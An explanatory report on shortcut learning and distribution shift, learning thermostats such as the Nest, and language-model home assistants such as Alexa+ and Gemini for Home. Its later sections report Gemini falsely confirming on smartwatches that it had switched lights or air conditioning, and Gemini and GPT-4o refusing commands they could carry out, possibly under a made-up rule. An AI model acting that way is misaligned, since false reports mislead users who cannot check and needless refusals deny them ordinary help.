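Classification worked at least as well on silence as on speech in 8 of the 15 comparisons. Three of those eight come from UCLASS, which contains only people who stutter, so the classifier was identifying the recording site rather than a diagnosis. Those three results show how much information about the room and microphone a recording contains. Among the four collections with a medical label, silence worked at least as well in 5 of the 12 comparisons.

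These five results are weaker evidence than they look. Three come from TORGO, which has 15 speakers, so the test group had about three people. The other two come from the depression interviews, where about 24% of participants were depressed. A program that answered "not depressed" for everyone would get an F1 score of about 0.66 on a group with that mix. The silence scores of 0.66 to 0.74 are barely better than that, and so are most of the scores for full speech, so the classifiers may have learned very little at all.

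The NeuroVoz result is perhaps the most worrying. All the speakers were reportedly recorded with the same equipment in the same environment, and the numbers of patients and healthy speakers are nearly equal, yet a classifier could still predict Parkinson's disease from silence almost as well as from speech. In MDVR-KCL, the classifier performed poorly once the speech was removed, as it should.

Jouaiti and Ma do not claim to have found the source of these cues. Loudness mattered most in one analysis of TORGO, and it can depend on where the microphone stood, but equalising the loudness did not lower the score for silence. Some of the cues could be clinical, because dysarthria affects breathing and a breath counts as silence here. Their study builds on earlier work on the Pitt collection, in which classifiers detected Alzheimer's disease from silence with nearly 100% accuracy, a result that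 breathing seems unlikely to explain.

Background sound can also mislead a classifier that has only a few examples to learn from. *SpurAudio* (2026) gave audio classifiers one or five recordings of each class, then tested them on new ones. Accuracy fell when the background of a new recording matched the backgrounds in another class's examples, and it fell further when these misleading backgrounds were as frequent as possible.

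### Models trained on very large datasets

Many builders now start from a foundation model, a network that someone else has already trained on an enormous and varied dataset, and adapt it to their task. Geirhos and colleagues were already sceptical in 2020 that larger, more varied datasets would get rid of shortcuts. A large enough collection of photographs will include some cows on beaches, but most of its cows will still be on grass, because that is where cows spend most of their time.

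Foundation models pick up shortcuts. One of the three methods in the silence study used wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech model, with a small classifier on top. It scored 0.90 on TORGO's silences, against 0.87 on the full recordings. Pretraining had evidently not removed the traces of the recording conditions, so the classifier could use them. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) cites similar findings in pathology, where foundation models for tissue slides encoded differences in scanners and in how laboratories prepared the slides. These differences severely reduced the accuracy of diagnoses based on the models.

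In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers took two general models that answer questions about pictures, Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion), and trained them further on varying proportions of pictures with misleading cues. As the proportion rose, both models did better on kinds of misleading cue they had not trained on, which suggests that resistance to shortcuts is partly a general skill. But both got worse on ordinary pictures, and the researchers suspect that some of the models' earlier accuracy on these came from shortcuts. Both models are small by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show how much larger ones would improve.

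### A limit on the damage

A builder would like a guarantee before launch that the error in new conditions will stay below some figure. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result of this kind. They call the training conditions the source and the new conditions the target:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + best joint error

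The divergence measures how much the source and target conditions differ, based on how often programs in the function class disagree with each other. For any two programs, the gap is the difference between how often they disagree in the source and how often they disagree in the target. Half the divergence is the largest such gap for any pair, and it lies between 0 and 1. The best joint error is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single program in the class achieves.

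The proof is short. Call the trained program h and the best joint program h*.

1. Whenever h is wrong in the target, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which they disagree in the target.
2. By the definition of divergence, they disagree in the target at most ½ × divergence more often than in the source.
3. Whenever they disagree in the source, at least one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement there is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

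Adding these up gives the bound. If a controller has a source error of 3%, half the divergence is 15%, and the best joint error is 2%, then its error in the new house is at most 0.03 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.20, or 20%. (When the builder estimates the divergence from samples, the bound gains an extra term that shrinks as the samples grow.)

An error guarantee of 20% is of little use to someone used to 3%, and the guarantee is usually worse in realistic cases. In the kitchen with the radio, suppose the only candidate programs are "follow the radio" and "follow the motion sensor". The radio program's source error is 5%. The two programs disagree in 18.5% of minutes before the change and 50% after it, so half the divergence is the difference, 31.5%. The best joint program follows motion, with an error of 15% in each condition, or 30% in total. Adding the three terms gives a bound of 66.5%. The radio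 program's actual error after the change is 50%, so the theorem holds, but the bound is higher than the 50% error expected from random guessing.

Larger function classes make the bound looser, because the divergence depends on the worst pair of programs in the class, and neural networks can represent very peculiar programs. Ben-David and colleagues show that a builder can estimate a closely related divergence by training a program to tell source data from target data. The better the program does, the greater the divergence. Zech and colleagues' network could identify the hospital almost perfectly, so half the divergence between Mount Sinai and the NIH must be close to 1 for networks of that type, and the bound allows an error of about 100%. The real networks did get worse when moved between those hospitals, but by far less than the bound allows.

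*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that estimating the best joint error usually takes at least some labelled data from the target. A builder with enough of that data could measure the target error directly. The theorem is more useful as an explanation, because it separates two reasons for failure: the new conditions look different, and no single program suits both the old and new conditions. Only the first reason can be detected from unlabelled data.

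### Accuracy on the line

The bound allows almost anything to happen after a shift, but results in practice are much more regular. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as logistic regression to modern neural networks, and measured each one's accuracy on a held-out test and again under changed conditions. They plotted the two accuracies against each other, stretching both scales near 0% and 100%. In most cases the points fell close to a straight line. The R² in this selection of their results is the share of variation that the line accounts for, with 1 being a perfect fit.

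| Training data | Changed conditions | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs of objects | A new collection made the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | A new collection made the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
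| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite and wildlife tasks come from WILDS, a set of benchmarks that test changes that happen in real use, such as a new hospital, a new camera site or the passage of time. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data changed its accuracy under both the original and the new conditions, but the linear relationship between the two stayed the same.

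Accuracy still fell after these shifts, often by a lot, but the drop was predictable, and models that did better on the held-out test generally did better afterwards too. If this were always so, a builder could ignore most of the worries about shortcuts and just try to raise the test score. But the R² values are high partly because the comparison covers a very wide range of models. A line that separates logistic regression from the best neural networks may not help much in choosing between two good networks. For example, the fifty copies had equal ImageNet scores but different results on pixelated photographs.

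Builders can also use this regularity to estimate a model's accuracy after a shift without labelling new data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement doesn't require labels, so a builder can find the line from unlabelled data and use it to estimate accuracy. When accuracy doesn't follow a line, agreement doesn't either, so the builder can tell when the estimate is unreliable.

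### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves. The most extreme was Camelyon17, a WILDS task in which a model trained to find tumours in tissue slides is tested on slides from a new hospital, which stains and images them differently. Among models with about 95% accuracy on the held-out test, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained after averaging each model's results over ten training runs, though strong data augmentation (training on deliberately distorted copies of the images) reduced it.

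Models that are more accurate before conditions change can also be less accurate afterwards. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a shortcut to the answer. With correct labels, the networks that scored better before the shift also scored better after it. When the researchers corrupted many of the labels and trained the networks until they had memorised every one, the networks that scored better before the shift scored worse after it. To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use irrelevant details of the picture, which can then lead to errors elsewhere. Stopping the training early restored the usual pattern. In a simpler simulation with wrong labels, adding more data raised accuracy before the shift and lowered it afterwards. Wrong labels are common in practice. For example,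 a system that learns from a family when to turn off the lights gets a wrong label whenever they forget the kitchen light at bedtime.

A more sweeping objection is that the line comes from averaging. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models on each of several tasks and searched the data from the new conditions for subsets where the trend reversed. In a collection of 71,433 chest X-rays from a hospital system not used in training, the correlation between models' accuracy before and after the shift was 0.86. Within a subset of 55,000 of those images, it was −0.60, so models that were more accurate before the shift tended to be less accurate on most of the new images. The overall correlation was still positive because those models did much better on the remaining images. Pleural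 conditions, which affect the lining around the lungs, were more common in the subset.

Anyone who searches a large dataset for a pattern that contradicts the overall trend is likely to find one. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues chose each subset using one group of models and measured the correlation on others. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and subsets of the hardest images showed almost no trend, so difficulty alone didn't explain the reversal. The reversal was weaker but still present when the two groups of models had entirely different designs. The size of the subsets varied greatly, though. In one benchmark, which tests whether models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons can recognise sketches, the subsets with a reversal contained only 6% to 8% of the images. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the line is "often" an artifact of averaging,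 but in the published version they write only that it "can be" one.

They also tested models that link pictures with text, without training them on these tasks, and found no reversal. The correlations ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against taking these results as proof of robustness, because the benchmarks are public and the models may already have seen the pictures. If the models had not seen them, both sets of conditions were new to the models.

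The kitchen example suggests how to reconcile the line with the exceptions. If the radio's agreement with "light wanted" had slipped from 95% to 90%, the radio rule would still have beaten the motion rule, because a shortcut that weakens a little is still worth using. The ranking flips only when the radio's agreement drops below 85%. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, another paper Salaudeen worked on, criticizes the benchmarks and argues that the line appears because many of them leave out the changes that would make a shortcut harmful to accuracy. In a Stanford HAI article, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, he objects to the assumption that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use.

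Benchmarks like WILDS record changes that happened in real hospitals and forests, so the linear trend between accuracy before and after a shift can't be dismissed as a laboratory artifact. But builders have trouble knowing beforehand whether the trend will hold. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting a model's accuracy after a shift without labelled data. The methods failed on datasets with a strong spurious correlation, but the same kind of method ranked models reasonably well on an image dataset split in a way that involved no such correlation.

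## How well have houses and thermostats that learn from their occupants worked?

In the 1990s Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, fitted his own home with more than 75 sensors for temperature, light, sound and motion, and put the heating, hot water, lighting and ventilation under computer control. Home automation had not caught on, and he and his colleagues thought this was partly because somebody had to tailor the software to each household. His home, known as the Adaptive House, was meant to program itself by observing its occupants.

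### Putting a price on discomfort

Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier, in *The Neurothermostat*, describe the controller they designed for the furnace. A controller that only saved energy would never switch the furnace on, so they also charged it for discomfort, in dollars. For each hour that someone is at home:

discomfort cost = (wage × hours lost ÷ 24) × (gap − 1)² ÷ 25

The gap is the difference in °C between the actual and preferred temperatures, and a gap of 1°C or less has no discomfort cost. "Hours lost" is the number of hours of work a person would lose during a day in a house 5°C too cold. With a wage of $28 an hour, one hour lost and a preferred temperature of 22.5°C, the discomfort of an hour at 18°C costs 57 cents. Running the furnace for an hour cost 71 cents. An empty house has no discomfort cost, however cold it gets.

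Every ten minutes, the controller compared all 4,096 ways of switching the furnace on and off over the next two hours, chose the one with the lowest expected cost and carried out its first step. To calculate the expected cost, it needed the probability that someone would be at home. The learned part of the controller, a look-up table and a small neural network, predicted this probability from the time, the day of the week and when the house had recently been occupied.

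Mozer and colleagues tested the controller in a simulation, using eight months of one resident's real comings and goings. They trained it on five months, tested it on the next month, and did this three times. The table shows the average combined daily cost of energy and discomfort.

| Heating policy | One hour lost | Three hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | $6.77 | $7.05 |
| 22.5°C at all times | $7.85 | $7.85 |
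| 22.5°C when someone is home, otherwise 18°C | $7.49 | $8.66 |
| Fixed schedule, from average departure and return times | $8.12 | $9.74 |

The learned controller cost about 10% less than the best alternative in each column. The fixed schedule did worse than no schedule at all, presumably because the resident often came home at a different time from the average and found the house cold. In further simulations, the learned controller still outperformed the alternatives when an invented resident came and went very erratically, though its costs rose. This is relevant because people often told the researchers that their lives were too irregular to predict.

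This is good evidence that a program can learn when a house will be occupied, but the simulation made the rest of the task easy by tightly specifying everything except one person's movements. The outdoor temperature was always 0°C, the simulated house warmed and cooled exactly as the controller expected, and the resident's preferred temperature never changed. A formula measured the controller's success in dollars.

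According to Yang and Newman's *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), an important conclusion from Mozer's months living in an adaptive house was that such a house must teach its occupants how it works, so that they can respond sensibly when it fails.

### What a turn of the dial means

In October 2011 Nest Labs, a Californian company that Google later bought, released the first mass-market American thermostat to use machine learning. It cost $249, when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. Owners changed the temperature whenever they liked for the first few days, and according to Google, the thermostat then created a weekly schedule. It also learned how quickly the house warmed up, so it could start the heating early enough. Nest did not publish the algorithm.

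Mozer's simulation took the preferred temperature as given, whereas the Nest had to infer it from the dial. Someone who turns the dial up at seven on a Wednesday morning may be too cold just then, perhaps because of a fever or a bad night's sleep, or may always want it warmer at that hour. The thermostat records the same time and temperature in both cases. This is another case of underspecification, because a program that treats the turn as a one-off fits the record as well as one that repeats it every week.

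Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014), in *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, quote an owner who set a learning thermostat to 75°F at 4:30 one Wednesday and later found the same setting on Monday, Tuesday, Thursday and Friday. Another man turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting and disliked the heat, and the thermostat began repeating the change every day. He had been pleased with the thermostat in February 2012, but by August he was thinking of removing it.

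Waiting for more evidence helps, but it has a price. Suppose that one dial turn in five reflects a lasting wish. Someone with a lasting wish repeats the turn at the same hour the next day 80% of the time, and someone without one repeats it 10% of the time. After a single turn, the chance that the wish is lasting is 20%. After a second turn the next day, it is

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67%

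and after a third it is 94%. A thermostat that acts on the first turn will usually be wrong. One that waits for the third makes a person with a real preference adjust the dial three days running, and a guest who stays for a week will mislead it anyway.

Owners complained about both kinds of error. The man with the visiting daughter thought the thermostat learned too quickly, while another owner called his "arrogant" because it went back to its own schedule after he had set a temperature for the evening. Faster learning would have pleased the second owner but annoyed the first even more.

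### Learning from a family

Yang and Newman interviewed 23 Nest users in 19 households, and ten of the households kept diaries for three weeks. Nine people thought the thermostat remembered their settings well enough, and eight thought it did not. Many of the satisfied users kept regular hours or rarely changed the temperature, which made their dial turns easier to interpret. Most of the users were men with technical jobs, so the general public may have found the thermostat more confusing.

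Several owners changed their behavior to suit the thermostat. One adjusted the dial constantly in the first week because it was fun, found the resulting schedule "all over the map", and erased it. After that he limited himself to three changes a day. This probably gave the thermostat cleaner data, but he had bought it to avoid managing a schedule. Months later, after he deleted some unwanted settings, the thermostat seemed to stop learning, and he never found out why.

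A household also produces very little data. A speech recogniser can learn from other people's recordings, but a family turns the dial a few times a day at most, and another family's turns are little help in predicting when this one gets up. Habits may change before the thermostat has enough data to predict them reliably. The technology journalist Stacey Higginbotham gives the examples of a child's bedtime changing and a woman starting to have hot flushes and wanting the house cooler at night. Higginbotham (2015), in *5 reasons why the ‘smart home’ is still stupid*, also points out that people share homes, so a program may have to decide whether a six-year-old's command overrides an adult's. The Nest's dial did not record who turned it. One father in Yang and Newman's study set his schedule by hand because he did not want the thermostat to learn from his family, who he thought set the temperature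 needlessly high or low.

His objection applies to people who live alone, too. People mostly turn the dial because they are uncomfortable, and seldom to save energy. A program that perfectly imitates how they use the dial will therefore learn to keep them comfortable, even if they bought it to cut their bills. One owner thought his house stayed warm longer than it would have if he had controlled the heating himself.

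Mistakes can also last a long time, because a thermostat can change its setting while nobody is home to notice. When Yang and colleagues returned to nine of the households 12 to 21 months after installation, most people had stopped checking the schedule, and people in four households were surprised by what the thermostat was doing. One man said he had faith in it, partly because it lit up when he put his hand near it.

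Yang and Newman suggest letting people mark a change as an exception, so that the program ignores it when learning. The mark would show whether the visiting daughter meant her turn of the dial as an exception. But they doubt that people always know whether a change is an exception when they make it.

### Blind sensors and forgotten settings

Much of what irritated Nest owners had little to do with learning. A feature called Auto-Away switched the house to an energy-saving temperature when the thermostat's motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours. In four of the ten households that kept diaries, it failed at least once to switch on when everyone was out. It also switched on when people were in. One man working at home noticed that he was getting hot, found the house at about 80°F, and turned the feature off. He still walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours to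 make sure it detected him. Another owner suspected that he had trained Auto-Away not to work by correcting it too often. He concluded only months later that the thermostat was on the wrong wall, a problem that a better learning algorithm could do little to fix.

The man who had turned off Auto-Away also cooled his empty house to 80°F at weekends, because he had left the "away" temperature there instead of at 85°F, his normal setting for an empty house. After a holiday, Higginbotham's lights began coming on by themselves at six in the evening and seven in the morning. Higginbotham had linked them to the Nest, which switched them on and off during long absences to make the house look occupied, and the link had not restored the old settings afterwards. Working this out took days because no screen showed why a light had come on.

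### Energy savings

Learning thermostats have done fairly well on measured energy use, which is a better guide than owners' impressions because many owners could not tell whether the thermostat saved them anything. *Evaluating the Nest Learning Thermostat* (Park, 2017) reports four British studies that Nest commissioned from the Behavioural Insights Team. The most rigorous was a randomised trial in 276 homes. Half received a Nest, and the rest kept a programmable timer, a room thermostat and radiator valves. From February to April, the Nest homes used 5.6% less gas (95% confidence interval 1.4% to 9.8%), and their occupants reported no loss of comfort. Some households refused the thermostat, so the comparison was not perfectly random.

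Park combines three of the studies to estimate a saving of 6% to 7% of the gas used for heating. This was worth about £26 a year to a medium-sized home, so recovering the £279 cost of an installed Nest would take 11 years.

American savings look larger, mostly because the comparison is different. In *Evaluation of the 2013–2014 Programmable and Smart Thermostat Program*, Aarish, Perussi and colleagues (2014) studied Indiana homes that had manual thermostats. A utility company gave 300 of them a Nest and another 300 an ordinary programmable thermostat. The Nest homes used 12.5% less gas for heating and the others used 5.0% less, a difference close to the British estimate. Cooling savings were almost the same, at 13.9% with a Nest and 13.1% with a programmable thermostat.

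Among people in the two Indiana groups who gave their age, 42% of those with programmable thermostats were over 65, compared with 13% of those with a Nest. Retired people are more often at home on weekdays, when a thermostat can save most by turning the heating down, so the age difference may explain part of the Nest's advantage. The temperature records suggest another reason, since only 37% of the homes with programmable thermostats seemed to rely on the program. Even a mediocre learned schedule could have done better than the programmable thermostats, because most of those homes didn't seem to use a schedule.

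These trials compare whole products, so they can't show how much of the saving came from learning and how much from the motion sensor or the phone app. Another of Park's studies comes closer to isolating an algorithm, because all of its roughly 20,000 homes already had a Nest. Nest offered half of them Seasonal Savings, which lowers the temperature by fractions of a degree when people are unlikely to notice. Heating gas use fell by 3.8%, give or take one percentage point, across all the homes that received the offer. Seasonal Savings doesn't have to infer what people want when they turn the dial, because it has a stated goal, makes only small changes and stops as soon as anyone adjusts the thermostat.

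The largest advertised figure deserves less weight because its baseline is a habit few people have. Google's *Nest thermostat Energy Savings* uses data from millions of thermostats between 2022 and 2024 to claim savings of up to 31% compared with keeping the house at 72°F all the time. In the Indiana survey, only 4% of people with manual thermostats had kept to a single temperature through the season. Google's *Save Energy and Live Comfortably with Nest Thermostat Savings* says the comparison may not match a typical customer's experience, and also gives average savings of 12% for heating and 15% for cooling, based on energy bills.

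*A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall*, on a trial in Washington state from 2013 to 2015, reports significant savings in the average home but wide variation between homes. Some people turned their heating up after getting a Nest thermostat. In California, Opower and Honeywell gave a different smart thermostat to randomly selected volunteer households, and it had little detectable effect on their energy use.

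### The smoke alarm that could mistake movement for a wave

Mistakes by a smoke alarm can be more dangerous than those by a thermostat, which usually waste a little money or make people slightly uncomfortable. In November 2013 Nest began selling the Nest Protect, a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that people could silence by waving an arm from up to 2.4 metres away. Nest stopped sales the following April because, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Nest Labs Suspends Sale of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Detector*, it had discovered in laboratory tests that the software could mistake other movement nearby for a wave and shut the alarm off. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced a recall in May. Its notice, *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014), covers about 440,000 alarms and mentions no reports of injuries or other incidents.

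Neither account explains how Nest built the wave detector, so it may have been a set of hand-written rules. Either way, one of the two possible errors is much worse than the other. If the alarm misses a real wave, it keeps sounding over burnt toast for a little longer. If it mistakes other movement for a wave during a fire, people may die. Suppose the second error is 10,000 times as bad as the first. The alarm should then go quiet only when the chance of a real wave is above 99.99%. A program trained to make as few errors as possible would go quiet at anything above 50%, because that training counts the two errors equally. Mozer's controller avoided this problem by pricing cold and gas separately.

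People also move differently in a fire. They run, wave smoke away from their faces and beckon to their children, and recordings of people in ordinary kitchens would include few examples of these movements. Nest disabled the gesture without waiting for a better way to detect it. It sent a software update to every alarm with an internet connection and a Nest account, and left the smoke detection on.

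## How dependable are language-model assistants at simple household commands?

A voice assistant gets a whole sentence, which ought to be easier to interpret than a turn of a learning thermostat's dial. People have used Amazon's Alexa, launched in 2014, and its rival, Google Assistant, to switch lights, set timers and play music. In 2025 Amazon began replacing Alexa with Alexa+, and Google began replacing Google Assistant with Gemini for Home. Both new assistants are built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They can handle requests that their predecessors could not, but many owners complain that they are worse at turning on the lights.

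### Two ways to turn off a light

Suppose a living room has a desk lamp and a floor lamp, only the floor lamp is on, and someone says "turn off the light". Both kinds of assistant first convert the sound to text. The older kind then follows a fixed procedure:

1. It looks for a keyword. "Turn off" selects a template with one blank, for the name of a device.
2. It fills the blank with the next words, "the light".
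3. It looks for that name in the list of names the owner has given to devices.
4. It sends "off" to the device it finds.

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, calls these assistants "template matchers" because they look for a keyword followed by one to three more words. He told Jennifer Pattison Tuohy this for a December 2025 Verge article, which Digitpatrox reposted as *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025).

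In this living room the third step fails because neither lamp is called "the light". A programmer needs to have written a rule for such cases, which might be to reply that there is no such device or to switch off every lamp in the room. The rule may not suit the speaker, but it produces the same result every time, so the speaker soon learns to say "turn off the floor lamp". A remark like "it's too bright in here" has no effect because it contains no keyword.

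The newer kind of assistant has no templates:

1. The language model receives the text, along with a list of the devices in the home, their current states and the functions each one offers.
2. It works out which device and which action the speaker means.
3. It writes a call, which is a line of code in the exact form that the device's interface accepts, such as living_room.floor_lamp.turn_off().
4. Ordinary software runs the call.
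5. The model composes a reply.

Amazon describes Alexa+ this way, and says its models can chain several calls to handle a request with several parts.

With two lamps, the model has an advantage at the second step because it can infer that "the light" means the lamp that is on. But it might also pick the desk lamp, pick both lamps, or conclude that the request is impossible. At the third step, it might write switch_off(), a function the lamp doesn't have. Even a correct call might fail to reach the lamp, and the model might still reply that the light is off.

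The same command can also produce different results on different evenings. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives the floor lamp 90% and the desk lamp 10%, someone who asks for the floor lamp in the same words every night will get the wrong lamp about three times a month. Riedl told Tuohy that a builder could suppress the randomness, but that the same assistant would then be worse at conversation and bedtime stories, which Amazon and Google both advertise. Suppressing it also wouldn't guarantee the right lamp, because a model that rated the wrong lamp as more likely would then pick it every night.

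### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

After Tuohy upgraded to Alexa+, it failed to run her coffee machine's routine reliably and gave a different reason almost every time. She wrote that the old assistants would nearly always turn on the lights if the owner used the exact names, while the new ones were inconsistent at lights, timers, music and routines. Dhruv Jain, who studies such systems at the University of Michigan, told her that his research had also found the newer assistants less reliable. She still made Alexa+ her smart-home software of the year. It responded to "I want it dimmer in here and warmer" by adjusting both the lights and the thermostat, and she found setting up a routine by voice a huge improvement on using the app.

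A reviewer had similarly mixed results with Alexa+ in The New York Times' *The smart home never quite worked. Now it’s getting an AI reboot* (2026). Alexa+ created a working routine to switch the porch light off at 10 p.m. When told to fade the bedroom light over an hour, it replied "OK" and switched the light off at once. It also set up an alert for when the back door had been open for 30 minutes. The alert worked in a test but went off a few hours later with the door closed. When the reviewer asked for motion alerts only during a two-week trip, Alexa+ correctly replied that routines did not support date ranges, which was disappointing but safer than quietly creating a routine that did something else.

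*One Year In, Your AI Voice Assistant Still Can't Do Its Job* (Cohen, August 2026) summarises two more assessments. Consumer Reports found the controls in Alexa+ buggy and its app slow. Tuohy and her colleague Nilay Patel said on a podcast that Gemini for Home felt slower than Google Assistant and often could not control devices it should have recognised. Cohen treats the agreement as proof of a single structural failure. That conclusion is too strong, because the assessments covered different products and a slow app is poor evidence about a language model.

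In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), from early November, a German reviewer describes giving up on Alexa+ after a week. When he named a lamp and the brightness he wanted, Alexa+ tried to turn up the heating. It mixed up rooms and devices, and even switching a light seemed to take a very long time. He went back to the old Alexa, writing that he would rather be told plainly that it couldn't help than have simple commands misunderstood.

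Opinions of Google's assistant began to improve later that month. Steele (2026), in *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users*, quotes a Reddit user who had put off the change and expected it to be horrible, but found it "great". Another, with four speakers and about 20 connected devices, said everything worked. One commenter credited the previous week's update, which was meant to make the assistant faster, and a colleague of Steele's confirmed that timers and lights had become much quicker. Others in the discussion still complained of mistakes.

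These are anecdotes, and none of them gives a failure rate. The polls are only slightly better evidence. *Gemini's rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* (Horne, 2026) includes a readers' poll about Gemini in cars, in which 29% of 598 votes were for "too chatty and unreliable" and 18% came from people who had already gone back to Google Assistant. But readers of an article about a fault are more likely than most to have had trouble. Comparisons with Google Assistant are also difficult to interpret because Google removed features from it in 2024 and 2025. Some Reddit users quoted by Steele suspect Google made it worse on purpose. Whatever the reason, an owner who remembers the assistant of 2023 and one who used it last month are comparing Gemini with different products.

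### Faults in the model and faults around it

A light can fail to respond for reasons other than an error by the language model, and several of the faults that annoyed Google's customers in the autumn of 2026 had such causes.

In early October, some owners could not change the colour of their lights. According to Gangwar (2026), in *Google Home can once again change smart light colors for you*, voice commands, the colour selector in the phone app and existing routines all failed. Google did not explain the fault, but it almost certainly lay in ordinary software, because interpreting a tap on a colour selector doesn't require a language model. In September, some small Nest speakers had stopped controlling lights with Swedish names, while English names still worked. The owner who reported this was still using the old Google Assistant (Keverenge, 2026, *Google is working to fix two more frustrating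 Home bugs*), although the problem sounds like a typical failure of a learned system on unfamiliar input.

In another, more troubling September fault, Gemini told people who gave it commands through a smartwatch that it had switched the lights or the air conditioning when it had not. McNeal (2026) reports in *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home* that Gemini still worked on phones and speakers, and that the Google Home app still worked on the watch. The fault was therefore probably in the software that links Gemini on the watch to the house. Whatever the cause, Gemini should not have confirmed an action without checking that the device had responded, because a user who is at work can't see whether the air conditioning at home is on.

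Google said it had fixed the watches. Horne reports that soon afterwards Gemini began refusing commands in some people's cars, with the message that it "cannot control smart home devices through Google Maps while driving". The same commands had worked for months, and one user found that they still worked in the Gemini app. The cause could have been a bug on Google's servers, a deliberate restriction, or a rule that the model had made up. Owners have no way to tell which, so the failure is hard to work around.

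Other faults do look like errors of interpretation. If a request about a lamp's brightness ends up at the heating, the model has probably misread it or written the wrong call. Google's lists of fixes contain milder examples. *Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs* (Schenck, 2026) describes the late October list, which includes misunderstood volume commands and confusion between ordinary timers and sleep timers, which stop music after a set time. The list also includes an alarm volume wrongly set to zero, which might have been a bad value in a generated call or a programming mistake.

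Google made two changes in November that are relevant to the two lamps. Gemini can now ask which device the speaker means when several match a request (Keverenge, 2026, *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands*). This is probably the right response to an ambiguous request, but someone who wants to avoid the question every night will have to say "the floor lamp", as they would have with the old assistant. The same update was meant to reduce unhelpful refusals. Two weeks later, Google fixed a fault that made Gemini lose track of a conversation, so that people could turn the living room lights off and then ask for them "back on". It also finished speeding up common commands (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*).

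Amazon attributed the failure to fade the lights in the Times test to a dimming bug, but it is unclear whether Alexa+ issued an incorrect command or the lighting software mishandled a correct one. Earlier, in The Verge's 2025 test of Alexa+, a bathroom fan only sometimes turned on when requested. That reviewer couldn't determine the cause either, but guessed that the model had mistranslated the request or the device's interface had a gap.

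### HomeBench

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) built 100 simulated homes for their benchmark, *HomeBench*, each with at least 47 devices, and tested 13 language models on typed commands. Each model received the state and functions of every device in the home and had to write the correct function calls. No speaker, network or lamp could break, so every failure came from the model's output or from the test itself.

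About half of the single-device commands were invalid, meaning they asked for a device or function the home did not have, so the correct output was an error message. On commands involving several devices, the model succeeded only if it got every part right. The table shows the success rates of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller o3-mini, which was trained to reason before answering. "With examples" means the prompt included four worked examples.

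| Kind of command | Test commands | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with examples | o3-mini with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, one device | 6,187 | 47% | 74% | 84% |
| Invalid, one device | 6,765 | 79% | 87% | 88% |
| Valid, several devices | 245 | 14% | 46% | 58% |
| Invalid, several devices | 97 | 0% | 62% | 64% |
| Valid and invalid parts mixed | 4,072 | 2% | 23% | 38% |

All 13 models date from early 2025 or before, so these scores do not measure today's assistants. They are still useful for showing how this kind of system fails.

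A model's success on valid commands is a poor guide to how it handles invalid ones. Without examples, GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3 each completed 47% of valid single-device commands, but Llama flagged fewer than 1% of the invalid ones, compared with 79% for GPT-4o. Llama seems to have usually responded to a request for a missing air purifier by writing a call anyway. GPT-4o sometimes rejected commands that it could have carried out. When a user asked for the bedroom light at 50%, for example, it returned an error, apparently because the light was off.

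Some of the failures reflect the test's strict formatting more than a lack of understanding. Li and colleagues found that about 34% of GPT-4o's failures involved output in the wrong format. In their example, the model put quotation marks around the name of a heating mode where the answer key had none. A programmer could make the receiving software accept both forms. Formatting errors may be why four examples helped so much, since examples show a model the required format as well as the task.

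The paper's most striking figure, GPT-4o's 0% success rate on invalid commands for several devices, is probably also due to the answer format. On the same commands, which involved 2.3 devices on average, the model's F1 score for individual operations was 55%. If the answer key expects one error message per device, a model that gave only one error message per command would have a success rate of 0% but an F1 score of about 61%. GPT-4o may therefore have noticed most of these errors but reported them in the wrong format.

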